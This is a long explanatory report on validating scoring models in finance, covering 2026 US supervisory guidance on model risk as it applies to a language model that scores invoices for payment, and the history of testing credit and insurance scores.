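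The new text keeps effective challenge in a slightly different form. The agencies describe it as the work of experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to bring about changes. They give pay and reporting lines far less attention than in 2011, though they mention misaligned incentives between model developers and validators. They also refer to "individuals", so on a plain reading, a second AI model that checks the first one's scores could assist the reviewers but could not replace them.

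Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The agencies say the principles still apply. They say a bank should learn what it can about the product's design and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with outcomes. If the bank customizes the product, it should document and justify the changes. This is also good advice for anyone who uses a vendor's language model, because they can compare its outputs with outcomes without access to its internals.

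### How much force the guidance has

The $30 billion figure indicates which banks the guidance is relevant to, but it does not exempt every smaller bank. The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many models or complex ones, or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

Larger banks are also free to depart from the guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If the system misreads a bank account number and the money goes to someone under sanctions, the bank may have broken the law regardless of how well it validated the score.

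In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve the term "unsafe or unsound" mainly for practices that have materially harmed a bank's finances or are likely to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their action on the subject in *Department of the Treasury, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* in September 2026. Under the proposed definition, 700 wrong payments a day at a $50 billion bank might not count as unsafe or unsound, particularly if the bank recovered most of the money.

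An opinion article in American Banker warns banks not to take too much comfort from all this. It notes that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labeled guidance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks monitor, test and challenge their generative AI. The prediction is plausible, but the GAO finding supports it less than it seems to, because the Act's definition of a rule includes non-binding policy statements.

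### Footnote 3

The agencies exclude generative AI in a footnote to the definition of a model, explaining that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.) For anything the document does not cover, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The footnote also confirms that the principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

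The footnote excludes generative AI from the guidance but does not tell banks to leave it uncontrolled. Its middle sentence applies to "any tools, processes, or systems" outside the guidance, which would include spreadsheets and fixed rules as well as AI. That sentence names no specific controls, so a bank could meet it with a full validation or, if its own policy is weak, with very little.

Bulletin 2026-13 repeats the exclusion in its highlights and its background section, but both times leaves out the sentence about the bank's own governance. A manager who read only the bulletin could easily conclude that generative AI needs no model controls.

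Commentators have mostly argued the opposite. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks must still deal with the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

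More federal guidance may follow. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would invite comments but create no duties. Banks that want to influence any new guidance may want to check whether the request has come out and when the comment period closes.

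### One system, three parts

The invoice system has a language model that reads the invoice and outputs a score, a recalibration layer that corrects the score, and a threshold rule that pays or escalates the invoice. The analysis below interprets how the text of SR 26-2 might apply to each part at the $50 billion bank. No agency has taken this position.

The rules do not cover the language model, because footnote 3 excludes all generative models, whether they return an essay or a number. Without that footnote, the model could reasonably be considered covered, since it is complex, relies on statistical methods, and produces a quantitative estimate, such as a confidence of 0.93.

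It is less clear whether the guidance covers decision models, because the agencies do not define "generative". Jev writes no free text, so a bank could reasonably class it as non-generative AI and apply the guidance in full. Microsoft's service that returns typed answers from an OpenAI model is harder to classify, since the underlying model also generates text for other customers. A bank could validate one product and not the other, although both do the same job in the same invoice system. It is safer to classify each product by what it does for the bank, which is to estimate a probability that triggers a payment.

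The recalibration layer has the strongest case for being in scope. Suppose the bank fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to 2,000 invoices that clerks have checked, and the layer then adjusts a raw score of 0.96 to 0.90. It applies statistical theory to input data to produce a quantitative estimate, and it does not generate content.

The main argument against coverage rests on the word "complex", which the agencies added in 2026. A logistic regression of this kind has two fitted numbers, so a bank could call it simple. The case would be stronger if the layer were a table that replaced each range of scores with the share of past invoices in that range that were right. Yet a simple correction can be badly wrong if the sample is old or leaves out a type of supplier. The bank might also argue that the layer is part of a generative system and shares that system's exclusion.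 The definition of a model covers a "method, system, or approach", so the parts could be treated separately or together.

If the layer is in scope, so is much of the language model. To validate the layer, the bank has to compare corrected scores with the true contents of invoices, and that comparison also shows how often the language model reads invoices correctly. The quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, and the layer's only input is the language model's score. Monitoring should therefore pick up any change in how the language model states its confidence, because it changes the layer's input data.

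A threshold rule such as "pay if the score is 0.9 or more" is deterministic. The agencies exclude deterministic rule-based processes and software that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind "their design or use", so the rule is out of scope if a manager picked 0.9 because it is a round number.

If an analyst chose 0.9 by estimating the error rate at each possible threshold and weighing the cost of a wrong payment against the cost of a clerk's time, the design rests on statistical and economic theory. The exclusion may then not apply, although the rule would still have to count as complex to be covered. Under a literal reading, a bank therefore has less to do if it chooses its threshold carelessly, which the agencies are unlikely to have intended.

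A better way to bring the threshold under the guidance is to treat it as part of how the bank uses the recalibration model. The guidance covers use as well as design, and warns that even a sound model can carry high risk if people misapply it. A corrected score has little exposure when clerks only glance at it, but that exposure becomes large when the bank applies a threshold to the score to release $14 million a day.

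A bank that examined each part separately could therefore validate the middle of its system thoroughly but barely check the two ends. Testing the whole path from invoice to payment under one policy would be better. Footnote 3 supports this because it leaves the excluded parts to the bank's own governance.

### What OCC examiners look at

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as payments, fraud detection and credit decisions. The OCC explains in a footnote that the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to non-generative and non-agentic models, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. Together the two documents are relevant to every part of the invoice system,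 but neither sets requirements.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. It will probably still influence what banks do, because they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it does not bind them like a rule, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts.

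The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, the agency says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The threshold rule is similar to that simple agent. SR 26-2 probably excludes the rule because it is simple and deterministic, but an examiner following the framework would look at it because it releases money.

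*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents nearly all the framework's details as things a bank "may" do. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system is for, what data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person has to step in. It may then classify the use by factors such as financial impact, autonomy and how easily someone can reverse a decision. The OCC also provides illustrative risk tiers.

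The framework distinguishes two kinds of human review. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person approves an output before anyone acts on it. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. In the invoice system, the 3,000 low-scoring invoices have a human in the loop. The other 7,000 have at most a human on the loop, and they lack even that if payments leave within seconds and the supervisor sees only a daily total, because nobody can then stop a wrong payment. Holding payments until the evening would delay them but give the supervisor a real chance to intervene.

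The OCC suggests that monitoring metrics, thresholds and escalation should reflect the possible consequences and how fast the system changes. It wants monitoring to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Averages can hide such events. Accuracy of 90% on the paid invoices could mean 700 small misreadings of amounts, or 699 of those and one $3 million payment to a fraudster's account. A calibration figure such as ECE would be the same in both cases because it counts every error equally.

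Under the framework, the range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing also depend on how material the use is. According to Morrison Foerster's account of model risk management, some of the established principles may be instructive for generative AI, but a bank may need to adapt them to systems that give different answers to the same input or that a vendor updates continuously. An annual review would suit a continuously updated system badly. If the vendor updates its model every two months, the bank could spend most of the year relying on tests of a version it no longer uses.

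The OCC doesn't specify what accuracy, calibration or error rate would be good enough, and it expects to revise the framework regularly. It discloses that it prepared the document with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which meets its own definition of human-in-the-loop control.

### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the playbook as a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies.

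That scope covers some of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Many state-chartered banks are far below $30 billion in assets, and the nonbank companies are outside the federal guidance altogether. The invoice company may be affected indirectly if it sends its payments through a licensed money transmitter, since an examiner could ask the transmitter about AI in its own processes. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported in November that state regulators were moving AI oversight into routine supervision and setting expectations for banks to document how they use AI. A company with no record of why it chose a threshold of 0.9 would have little to show an examiner.

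### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors elsewhere have drawn the boundary in different places, and none of the three main texts contains an exclusion like footnote 3.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a language model that reads invoices could qualify. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of their model controls to complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions. A single threshold is hardly complex, but a policy with different thresholds for each supplier, currency and amount might be.

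Canada's approach is the broadest. In September 2025, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. The language model and the recalibration layer would probably both count as models, and the institution would then scale its controls to the risk of each.

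In July 2025, the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. It asks that banks be able to understand these models and that better performance justify any extra complexity. An invoice reader does not calculate capital, so the guide would not apply to it, whatever technology it used.

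## How have lenders validated credit scores, and where did that fail?

Lenders validate a credit score by waiting to see which borrowers repay, then comparing the results with what the score predicted. Scores validated this way have been better at ranking borrowers than at predicting how many will default. During the US boom in subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records), a model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted fewer than half of the defaults among loans made in 2004. Lenders also can't check a score's predictions for applicants they rejected, because they never learn whether those people would have repaid.

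Scoring models were already more than 50 years old when the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), or Bulletin 1997-24, gave national banks guidance on using them. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, but it remains a clear account of what a score needs at each stage of its life cycle.

### Building a score from old loans

A lender first has to decide what counts as a bad loan and how long to wait for one to go bad. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a study of US mortgages, counted a loan as defaulted if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or went bankrupt, the lender wrote the loan off, or foreclosure began. A shorter window gives results sooner but misses loans that fail later.

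The lender then fits a model to past applications whose outcomes it knows. This is traditionally a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic of the applicant a weight. According to the OCC, a new borrower's quality may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, so developers use applicants from two to three years before the model goes into service. The scores are therefore already somewhat out of date when the lender starts using the model.

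For that reason, a lender should test the model on loans made after those used to build it. Kiefer and Mayock trained models on each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and used each model to predict defaults for every year, which made 169 combinations. Both logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could be very inaccurate outside the year they were trained on. Default rates varied widely over the period, from about 12% of the loans made in 2007 to 1.4% of home-purchase loans made in 2015. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little for the random forest.

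### Measuring how well a score separates borrowers

Credit analysts usually report discrimination as a Gini coefficient, also called the accuracy ratio. It is AUROC rescaled so that random scoring gets 0 instead of 0.5:

Gini = 2 × AUROC − 1

Lenders also commonly use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), which measures how far apart the scores of defaulters and repaying borrowers are. At each possible score, the analyst takes the share of defaulters who scored at or below it and subtracts the share of repaying borrowers who did. KS is the largest of these gaps.

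Both measures also work for invoices. In the earlier table of 1,000 invoices, the inflated score was 0.90 for 185 of the 200 misread invoices (92.5%) but for only 65 of the 800 correct ones (8.1%), so KS is 0.84. AUROC was 0.92, so Gini is also 0.84. (The two always match when a score takes only two values.)

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published the working paper *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* in 2005. It reports that Gini tends to fall between 50% and 80% for banks' rating systems. The AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 that Liu and colleagues measured for AI decision models convert to a Gini of only 34% to 46%, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The Committee warns that Gini depends heavily on the mix of borrowers and concludes that nobody can set a meaningful general minimum. The precision of the estimate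 depends mainly on the number of defaulters, so a Gini estimated from 10,000 loans with 50 defaults is less precise than the sample size suggests.

### From a score to a decision

A lender cannot work out how much money it will lose from a ranking alone, so it maps each score to odds. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 means 60 good accounts for every bad one, or a default probability of 1 in 61. If every 20 points doubles the odds, a good loan earns $200 and a bad one loses $6,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 30 to 1. Those odds correspond to a score of 180, so the lender sets its cut-off there.

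In the OCC's example, the market then changes and the odds halve at every score. A score of 200 now means 30 good accounts for each bad one. The score still ranks borrowers as well as before, so Gini and KS could stay the same. The OCC notes that developers often call a model valid based on ranking alone. But the break-even score has risen to 200. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 180, where the odds are now 15 to 1, it loses $3,000 on every 16 loans it makes at that score.

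Staff sometimes override the score, and the OCC recommended tracking two override rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom staff reject, and the low-side rate is the share below it whom staff approve. If 400 people score below the cut-off and staff approve 20 of them, the low-side rate is 5%. The bulletin asked banks to record the reason for each override and check how the resulting loans performed, because frequent overrides may mean the model is missing something important. Overrides can also conceal discrimination, for example if staff make more exceptions for one ethnic group than for another with similar scores.

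Some banks sent a middle band of scores, say 190 to 210, to an analyst and left those cases out of their override reports. The OCC called the omission inappropriate, since marginal cases are where a bank most needs to know whether the score works. For the same reason, an organization that sorts AI outputs into three confidence tiers and sends the middle tier to a person should record how often that person disagrees with the AI.

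### Watching a score in use

Since repayment records take up to two years to arrive, lenders also need earlier warnings. The OCC distinguished front-end reports, which compare current applicants with those used to build the model, from back-end reports, which compare actual defaults with expected ones. The best-known front-end measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts applicants into score bands and adds up, over all the bands:

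PSI = Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the band's share has not changed and positive if it has risen or fallen. The figures in this example are invented.

| Score band | Share before | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 600 to 659 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| 660 to 719 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
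| 720 and above | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

Lenders customarily take no action on a value below 0.1, investigate a value from 0.1 to 0.25, and may rebuild the model if the value is above 0.25. GARP, an association of risk professionals, calls values under 0.1 excellent and those over 0.25 poor. The lender in the example should find out why its applicants have changed.

These limits are rules of thumb that ignore sample size. With a few hundred applicants, chance alone can produce a noticeable PSI, while with a million, even a trivial PSI reflects a real change. The index also doesn't measure repayment, so it can be zero even when defaults double in every band.

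The OCC described banks that mailed credit offers to people in a chosen range of scores and then lost far more than they had projected. Borrowers at each score behaved almost exactly as the model predicted, but too many of the people who accepted had scores at the weak end of the range. A bank therefore has to monitor both the mix of scores among its borrowers and the outcome at each score.

The OCC asked bank managers to understand their models, use them only for their intended purpose and validate them regularly. It treated a vendor's recommended checks as the minimum. It suggested monthly or quarterly reports for banks with many loans, and a log of events, such as a new marketing campaign, that might explain a later change in performance. OCC examiners (1997) had found some banks whose staff lacked the training to monitor a score, and some that applied scores to products or regions for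 which nobody had tested them.

When a score deteriorated, the OCC let banks move the cut-off, lend to a narrower group, replace the model, or do nothing if they had good evidence that the change was small and temporary. Moving the cut-off was the easiest option, while a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

### Back-testing default probabilities

Under the Basel rules, large banks can use their own estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital they need, if supervisors approve. A bank that sets its estimates too low holds too little capital, so it has to compare them regularly with actual defaults. Banks usually do this back-testing separately for each rating grade, a group of borrowers with similar risk.

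The standard tool is the binomial test. Suppose a grade has 1,000 borrowers and a default probability of 1%, so that the bank expects 10 defaults a year. Some years will have more by chance. The test finds the number of defaults that would occur no more than 1% of the time if the estimate were right. A common approximation for this limit is

n × PD + 2.33 × √(n × PD × (1 − PD))

where n is the number of borrowers, PD is the default probability and 2.33 is the value that goes with 99% confidence. The result is 10 + 2.33 × 3.15, or about 17. The approximation is rough when defaults are this rare, and the exact calculation gives 19. With 19 or more defaults, the bank concludes that its estimate was too low.

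The calculation assumes that one borrower's default makes no other default more likely. But a recession or the closure of a large employer can push many borrowers into default together. The Basel Committee calculated how the limit changes when borrowers' finances partly depend on a shared factor such as the economy. It calls the strength of that dependence "asset correlation".

| Asset correlation | Limit for 1,000 borrowers | Limit for 10,000 borrowers |
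|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (1.9%) | 125 (1.25%) |
| 5% | 35 (3.5%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| 10% | 49 (4.9%) | 470 (4.7%) |

A tenfold increase in borrowers brings the limit much closer to the expected 1% if defaults are independent, but barely moves it if defaults have a correlation of 5%, because the same economy affects all the borrowers.

A bank therefore must choose between two weak tests. If it uses the limit of 19, it will often reject a good estimate. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, simulated correlated defaults among borrowers whose true default probability was 5%. A test that should have rejected correct estimates 5% of the time rejected them 22% to 37% of the time. But if the bank raises the limit to 35, a grade whose true default rate is 2%, twice the estimate, will pass in most years.

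Banks' validation results depend heavily on whether the test allows for correlated defaults. Casellina and colleagues tested the default probabilities that 45 EU banks had assigned to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. Under the plain binomial test, 16.7% of the lending was in grades whose estimates were too low. The figure fell to about 3% after the researchers allowed for correlation between borrowers and from one year to the next.

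A large sample can also make a tiny error look serious. One grade had 9,493 borrowers, an estimated default probability of 1.54% and an actual default rate of 1.75%. It failed the plain test, so about €29 billion of lending was classed as miscalibrated, but an estimate just 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed. Banks need to look at the size of a gap as well as whether it passes a test. The Basel Committee concluded that no really powerful test of calibration was available, and suggested using the binomial test as an early warning to prompt a closer look.

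### The applicants nobody lent to

All of these checks rely on borrowers who got a loan. A lender that rejects everyone who scores below 180 has no repayment records for them, so it can't tell whether 180 is the right cut-off or whether the score predicts repayment in that range. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes using methods known as reject inference.

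The cheapest method is to extrapolate. The lender assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar characteristics, then refits the model with those assumed outcomes. This works if the decision depended only on information in the model, but fails if a loan officer turned people down for some other reason, such as an evasive answer about a job. Those applicants were riskier than their records suggest. The lender cannot tell from its own data which is the case.

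Lenders see some real outcomes below the cut-off from low-side overrides, where staff approve applicants despite their low scores. But staff chose those people because they looked better than their scores, so if they repay well, that doesn't mean others with the same scores would. Lenders can also buy credit bureau data showing how rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders. Those loans may have been smaller or had different interest rates, and people whom every lender rejected have no such record.

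Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the best evidence comes from approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off. Suppose a lender that rejects 5,000 people a year approves 250 of them by lottery. If 50 of the 250 default, the estimated default rate for all 5,000 is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

At $6,000 for each bad loan and $200 for each good one, the experiment loses $260,000, and the lender has to wait two years for the result. Narrower score bands need more approvals to reach the same precision. Defaulting can also harm borrowers, which limits how far below the cut-off a responsible lender can go. The lender has to keep repeating the lottery because each result applies to that year's applicants and conditions.

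### When lenders changed their behaviour

The best-known failure came from lenders selling subprime mortgages instead of keeping them. In the late 1990s they kept most of these loans on their own books, but by 2006 they sold about 85% of them to investors through securitization, which bundles loans into securities. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) asked whether a default model from the earlier period still worked in the later one.

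One logistic regression, fitted to loans made from 1997 to 2000, predicted default from the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate and other recorded facts. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The average error rose to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

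They argue that lenders stopped collecting soft information, meaning facts a loan officer can learn but cannot easily document. An officer might discover that an applicant is about to lose a job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. A lender that sells the loan has much less reason to find this out than one that keeps it, because investors set the price from the credit score and other recorded facts. As a result, later borrowers were riskier than earlier borrowers with the same score.

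Several results support this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50% in 2006, so lenders seem to have relied less on what else they knew about borrowers. From 2003, the model's errors were larger for borrowers who had provided little documentation, for whom soft information matters most. Models fitted to earlier loans had an average error close to zero when predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization became dominant.

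Falling house prices explain part of the later failure. For 2006 loans, the error fell from 25.5 to 15.1 points when the researchers refitted the model with all the loans up to 2005. It fell to 6.1 points when they also added the actual path of house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known at the time. House prices don't explain the errors on 2004 loans well, though, because national prices had not yet fallen below their level of two years earlier.

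Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitization is the main cause, because default models kept failing on loans made after the private market for mortgage securities largely disappeared around 2008. They attribute the failures to changes in how the facts on an application relate to later events that trigger default. Securitization may still have made the failure worse in the 2000s, as Rajan and colleagues' comparison of loan types suggests. Under either explanation, the models failed because the relationship between recorded facts and defaults had changed.

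Monitoring applicants' scores would not have revealed the problem. Borrowers would have appeared to be improving, because average credit scores in the subprime market rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. The published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), emphasizes that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported information suggested the borrower was worse.

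### The dispute over 620

A cut-off can also change how carefully people check the cases near it. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied more than one million US home loans from 2001 to 2006. Lenders commonly used a score of 620 on FICO, the standard US credit score, as a dividing line. Borrowers at 620 should be very slightly safer than those at 619. But low-documentation loans just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it, by 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%. More than twice as many securitized loans were just above the line as just below it.

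The researchers argue that lenders checked borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully because investors were more willing to buy their loans. They attribute the extra defaults above 620 to securitization because the borrower characteristics and loan terms they could observe were otherwise similar on both sides of that score.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), explain the same pattern differently. They trace the 620 rule to guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which told lenders to examine applicants below certain scores more closely. If so, lenders would have relaxed their checks at 620 whether or not they planned to sell the loan. The original study's main data contained only securitized loans, so it could not show whether the share of loans sold rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, and found that the number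 of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share that lenders sold did not.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly pooled the market for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the market for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, but not in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both securitized and bank-held loans and again concluded that securitization had affected the screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers.

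Bubb and Kaufman's criticism seriously weakens the 620 cut-off as evidence about securitization. But both sides agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully just above 620 than just below it, and that more of those loans went bad. That finding matters most to anyone setting a threshold. The invoice company should expect something similar at its 0.9 threshold. Clerks correct the invoices just below it, so after review the ones just above it may well contain the most errors.

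### What carries over to AI confidence

Most of the lenders' routine would work for a confidence score. The invoice company can define an error before it starts counting, test the score on later invoices, measure ranking and calibration separately, and track how often clerks overrule the AI.

AI errors can also be correlated, as loan defaults can. If a supplier adopts a new layout that the AI misreads, all of that supplier's invoices may be wrong together. Suppose the company checks 1,000 paid invoices, 20 from each of 50 suppliers, and the scores imply a 4% error rate, or 40 errors. If errors were independent, more than about 50 would suggest at 95% confidence that the scores are too high. If errors within a supplier have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 invoices provide only about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 62. The company's actual error rate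 of 10% would produce around 100 errors and exceed both limits, but a smaller excess could be too small to show that the scores are too high.

The population stability index (PSI) transfers less well to AI confidence scores. If an update raises the share of invoices scoring 0.9 or more from 70% to 80%, the PSI for the bands above and below that cutoff is 0.054. This is too small to require action under the customary limits, even though the company now pays 1,000 more invoices a day without review. Narrower bands could give a higher figure, but a company with a fixed threshold should track its coverage directly.

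The mortgage failures are a warning about testing a score while people still check everything. Clerks who see every invoice may know from a phone call that a supplier has not changed its bank account, and suppliers may take more care when clerks send bad invoices back. Once the company stops reviewing high-scoring invoices, it may lose both safeguards and have a higher error rate than it measured during the trial.

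Selective labels leave a lender without outcomes for low scores and the invoice company without outcomes for high ones. The company can fill its gap far more easily, because a clerk can check a random paid invoice in minutes, whereas a lender has to risk money and wait two years.

A credit score predicts an outside event from a fixed list of inputs, such as payment history, and an analyst can examine each input and its weight. When a language model generates a confidence score for its own answer, the company has no such list to inspect, so it has to rely more on outcomes to validate the score.

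A lender usually keeps a score for years and decides when to replace it, but a language model's vendor may replace the model at any time. A company using the model to read invoices can still test the new version on old invoices whose correct contents it already knows. These invoices stay useful for testing longer than a lender's repayment records do, because repayment depends on the economy at the time, while the correct total on an old invoice never changes.

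## How have insurance scores been tested and approved?

US insurers test a credit-based insurance score by checking whether customers with low scores cost more in claims than customers with high ones. In many states they must also file the scoring model with a regulator. Two large public studies in the 2000s found that the scores predict claims even after allowing for driving record, age and other facts insurers already use. One of them also found that only a small part of this predictive power comes from the scores acting as a proxy for race. Such studies take years, and their results stay useful only while the scoring formula stays the same, which a company relying on a vendor's language model can't count on.

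### What the score predicts

A credit-based insurance score uses much the same records as a credit score, such as late payments and how close a person is to a credit limit. But insurers use it to estimate how many claims a customer will file, or how much those claims will cost, not whether the customer will pay the premium. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, released the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By the time of the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the 15 largest US car insurers all used such scores.

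Developers build insurance scores the same way as credit scores, but fit them to claims on old policies instead of loan repayments. Insurers can get results sooner than lenders. *A Statistical Analysis of the Relationship Between Credit History and Insurance Losses*, from the University of Texas's Bureau of Business Research, used policies from early 1998 and only the next 12 months of losses.

Most customers file no claim in a given year, so an insurer can't use the score to tell which driver will crash. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars even among the tenth of customers with the lowest scores. An insurer can accept this because the whole group's premiums pay for the few who claim. The invoice company collects no premium on the invoices its AI reads correctly, so it has to absorb each wrong payment or recover the money.

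### Loss ratios and lift charts

The usual test uses the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. The insurer sorts policies by score, divides them into equal groups and calculates the ratio for each. In this invented example, an insurer has 5,000 car policies and has not yet used the score to set prices.

| Score band | Average premium | Average claims | Loss ratio | Relative to all policies |
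|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,200 | $960 | 80% | 1.20 |
| Second | $1,100 | $770 | 70% | 1.05 |
| Third | $1,000 | $650 | 65% | 0.98 |
| Fourth | $900 | $540 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Highest fifth | $800 | $400 | 50% | 0.75 |
| All policies | $1,000 | $664 | 66.4% | 1.00 |

The lowest fifth cost 2.4 times as much in claims as the highest fifth. But the insurer was already charging the lowest fifth 1.5 times as much, perhaps because they were younger or had worse driving records. Dividing claims by premiums gives the loss ratio, which accounts for that difference in price. The lowest fifth's loss ratio was still 1.6 times the highest fifth's, and this remaining gap is what the score adds. If every fifth had a loss ratio of about 66%, the score would not help set prices, however well it predicted claims. To bring all five to 66.4%, the insurer would have to raise the average premium in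 the lowest fifth to about $1,446 and cut it in the highest to about $602.

A lift chart shows the last column as bars. Analysts make the chart with policies that were not used to build the model, and look for a steady slope and a wide gap between the first and last bars. Charting only actual losses tests just the ranking, so analysts often plot predicted losses beside them to check the amounts too.

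Actuaries can compare two models with a double lift chart. They sort policies by the ratio of one model's prediction to the other's, then check which model was closer to the actual claims where the two disagree most. The invoice company could do something similar when its vendor releases a new version, starting with the invoices whose scores changed most.

The loss ratio test assumes that the existing premiums are right. If an insurer undercharges young drivers, and young drivers tend to have low scores, some of the score's apparent predictive power will come from age. A more thorough test is to put the score and all the other rating factors into one model and check whether the score still predicts losses. Insurers mostly do this with generalized linear models (GLMs), a family of methods that includes logistic regression.

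The invoice company should ask the same question about a confidence score. If it already knows that the AI often misreads handwritten invoices, a score that is low for handwriting and high for everything else adds no information.

### Getting a model past a state regulator

US states regulate insurance, and their laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer files its rates, and often the model behind them, with the state's insurance department. Some states make the insurer wait for approval before using the rates. Others let it use them as soon as it files, and the regulator can object later, so a filed model may not have been approved.

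Most rules on credit-based scores follow a model law that the National Conference of Insurance Legislators published in 2002. It requires insurers to file their scoring models and forbids them to refuse, cancel or raise the price of a policy solely because of credit information. According to the FTC, 27 states had adopted the model law or something very similar by June 2006, and seven others also required insurers to file their scoring methods. Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance, while California and Massachusetts effectively did so through rate regulation.

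Some states also made the models public. Insurers told the FTC that most insurers responded by using different models in those states, so that competitors wouldn't see the ones they used elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore examine a model, but not necessarily the one used to price most of an insurer's policies.

In 2020, the actuarial task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators, adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models. The paper lists what a reviewer can request and ranks the items by importance, so that a simple model needs less paperwork. Reviewers can ask where the data came from, how the insurer divided it between building and testing the model, how strongly each variable affects the result, and how the model performed on data not used to build it. They can also ask how much existing customers'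 premiums would change and request a rational explanation of why each variable should be related to losses.

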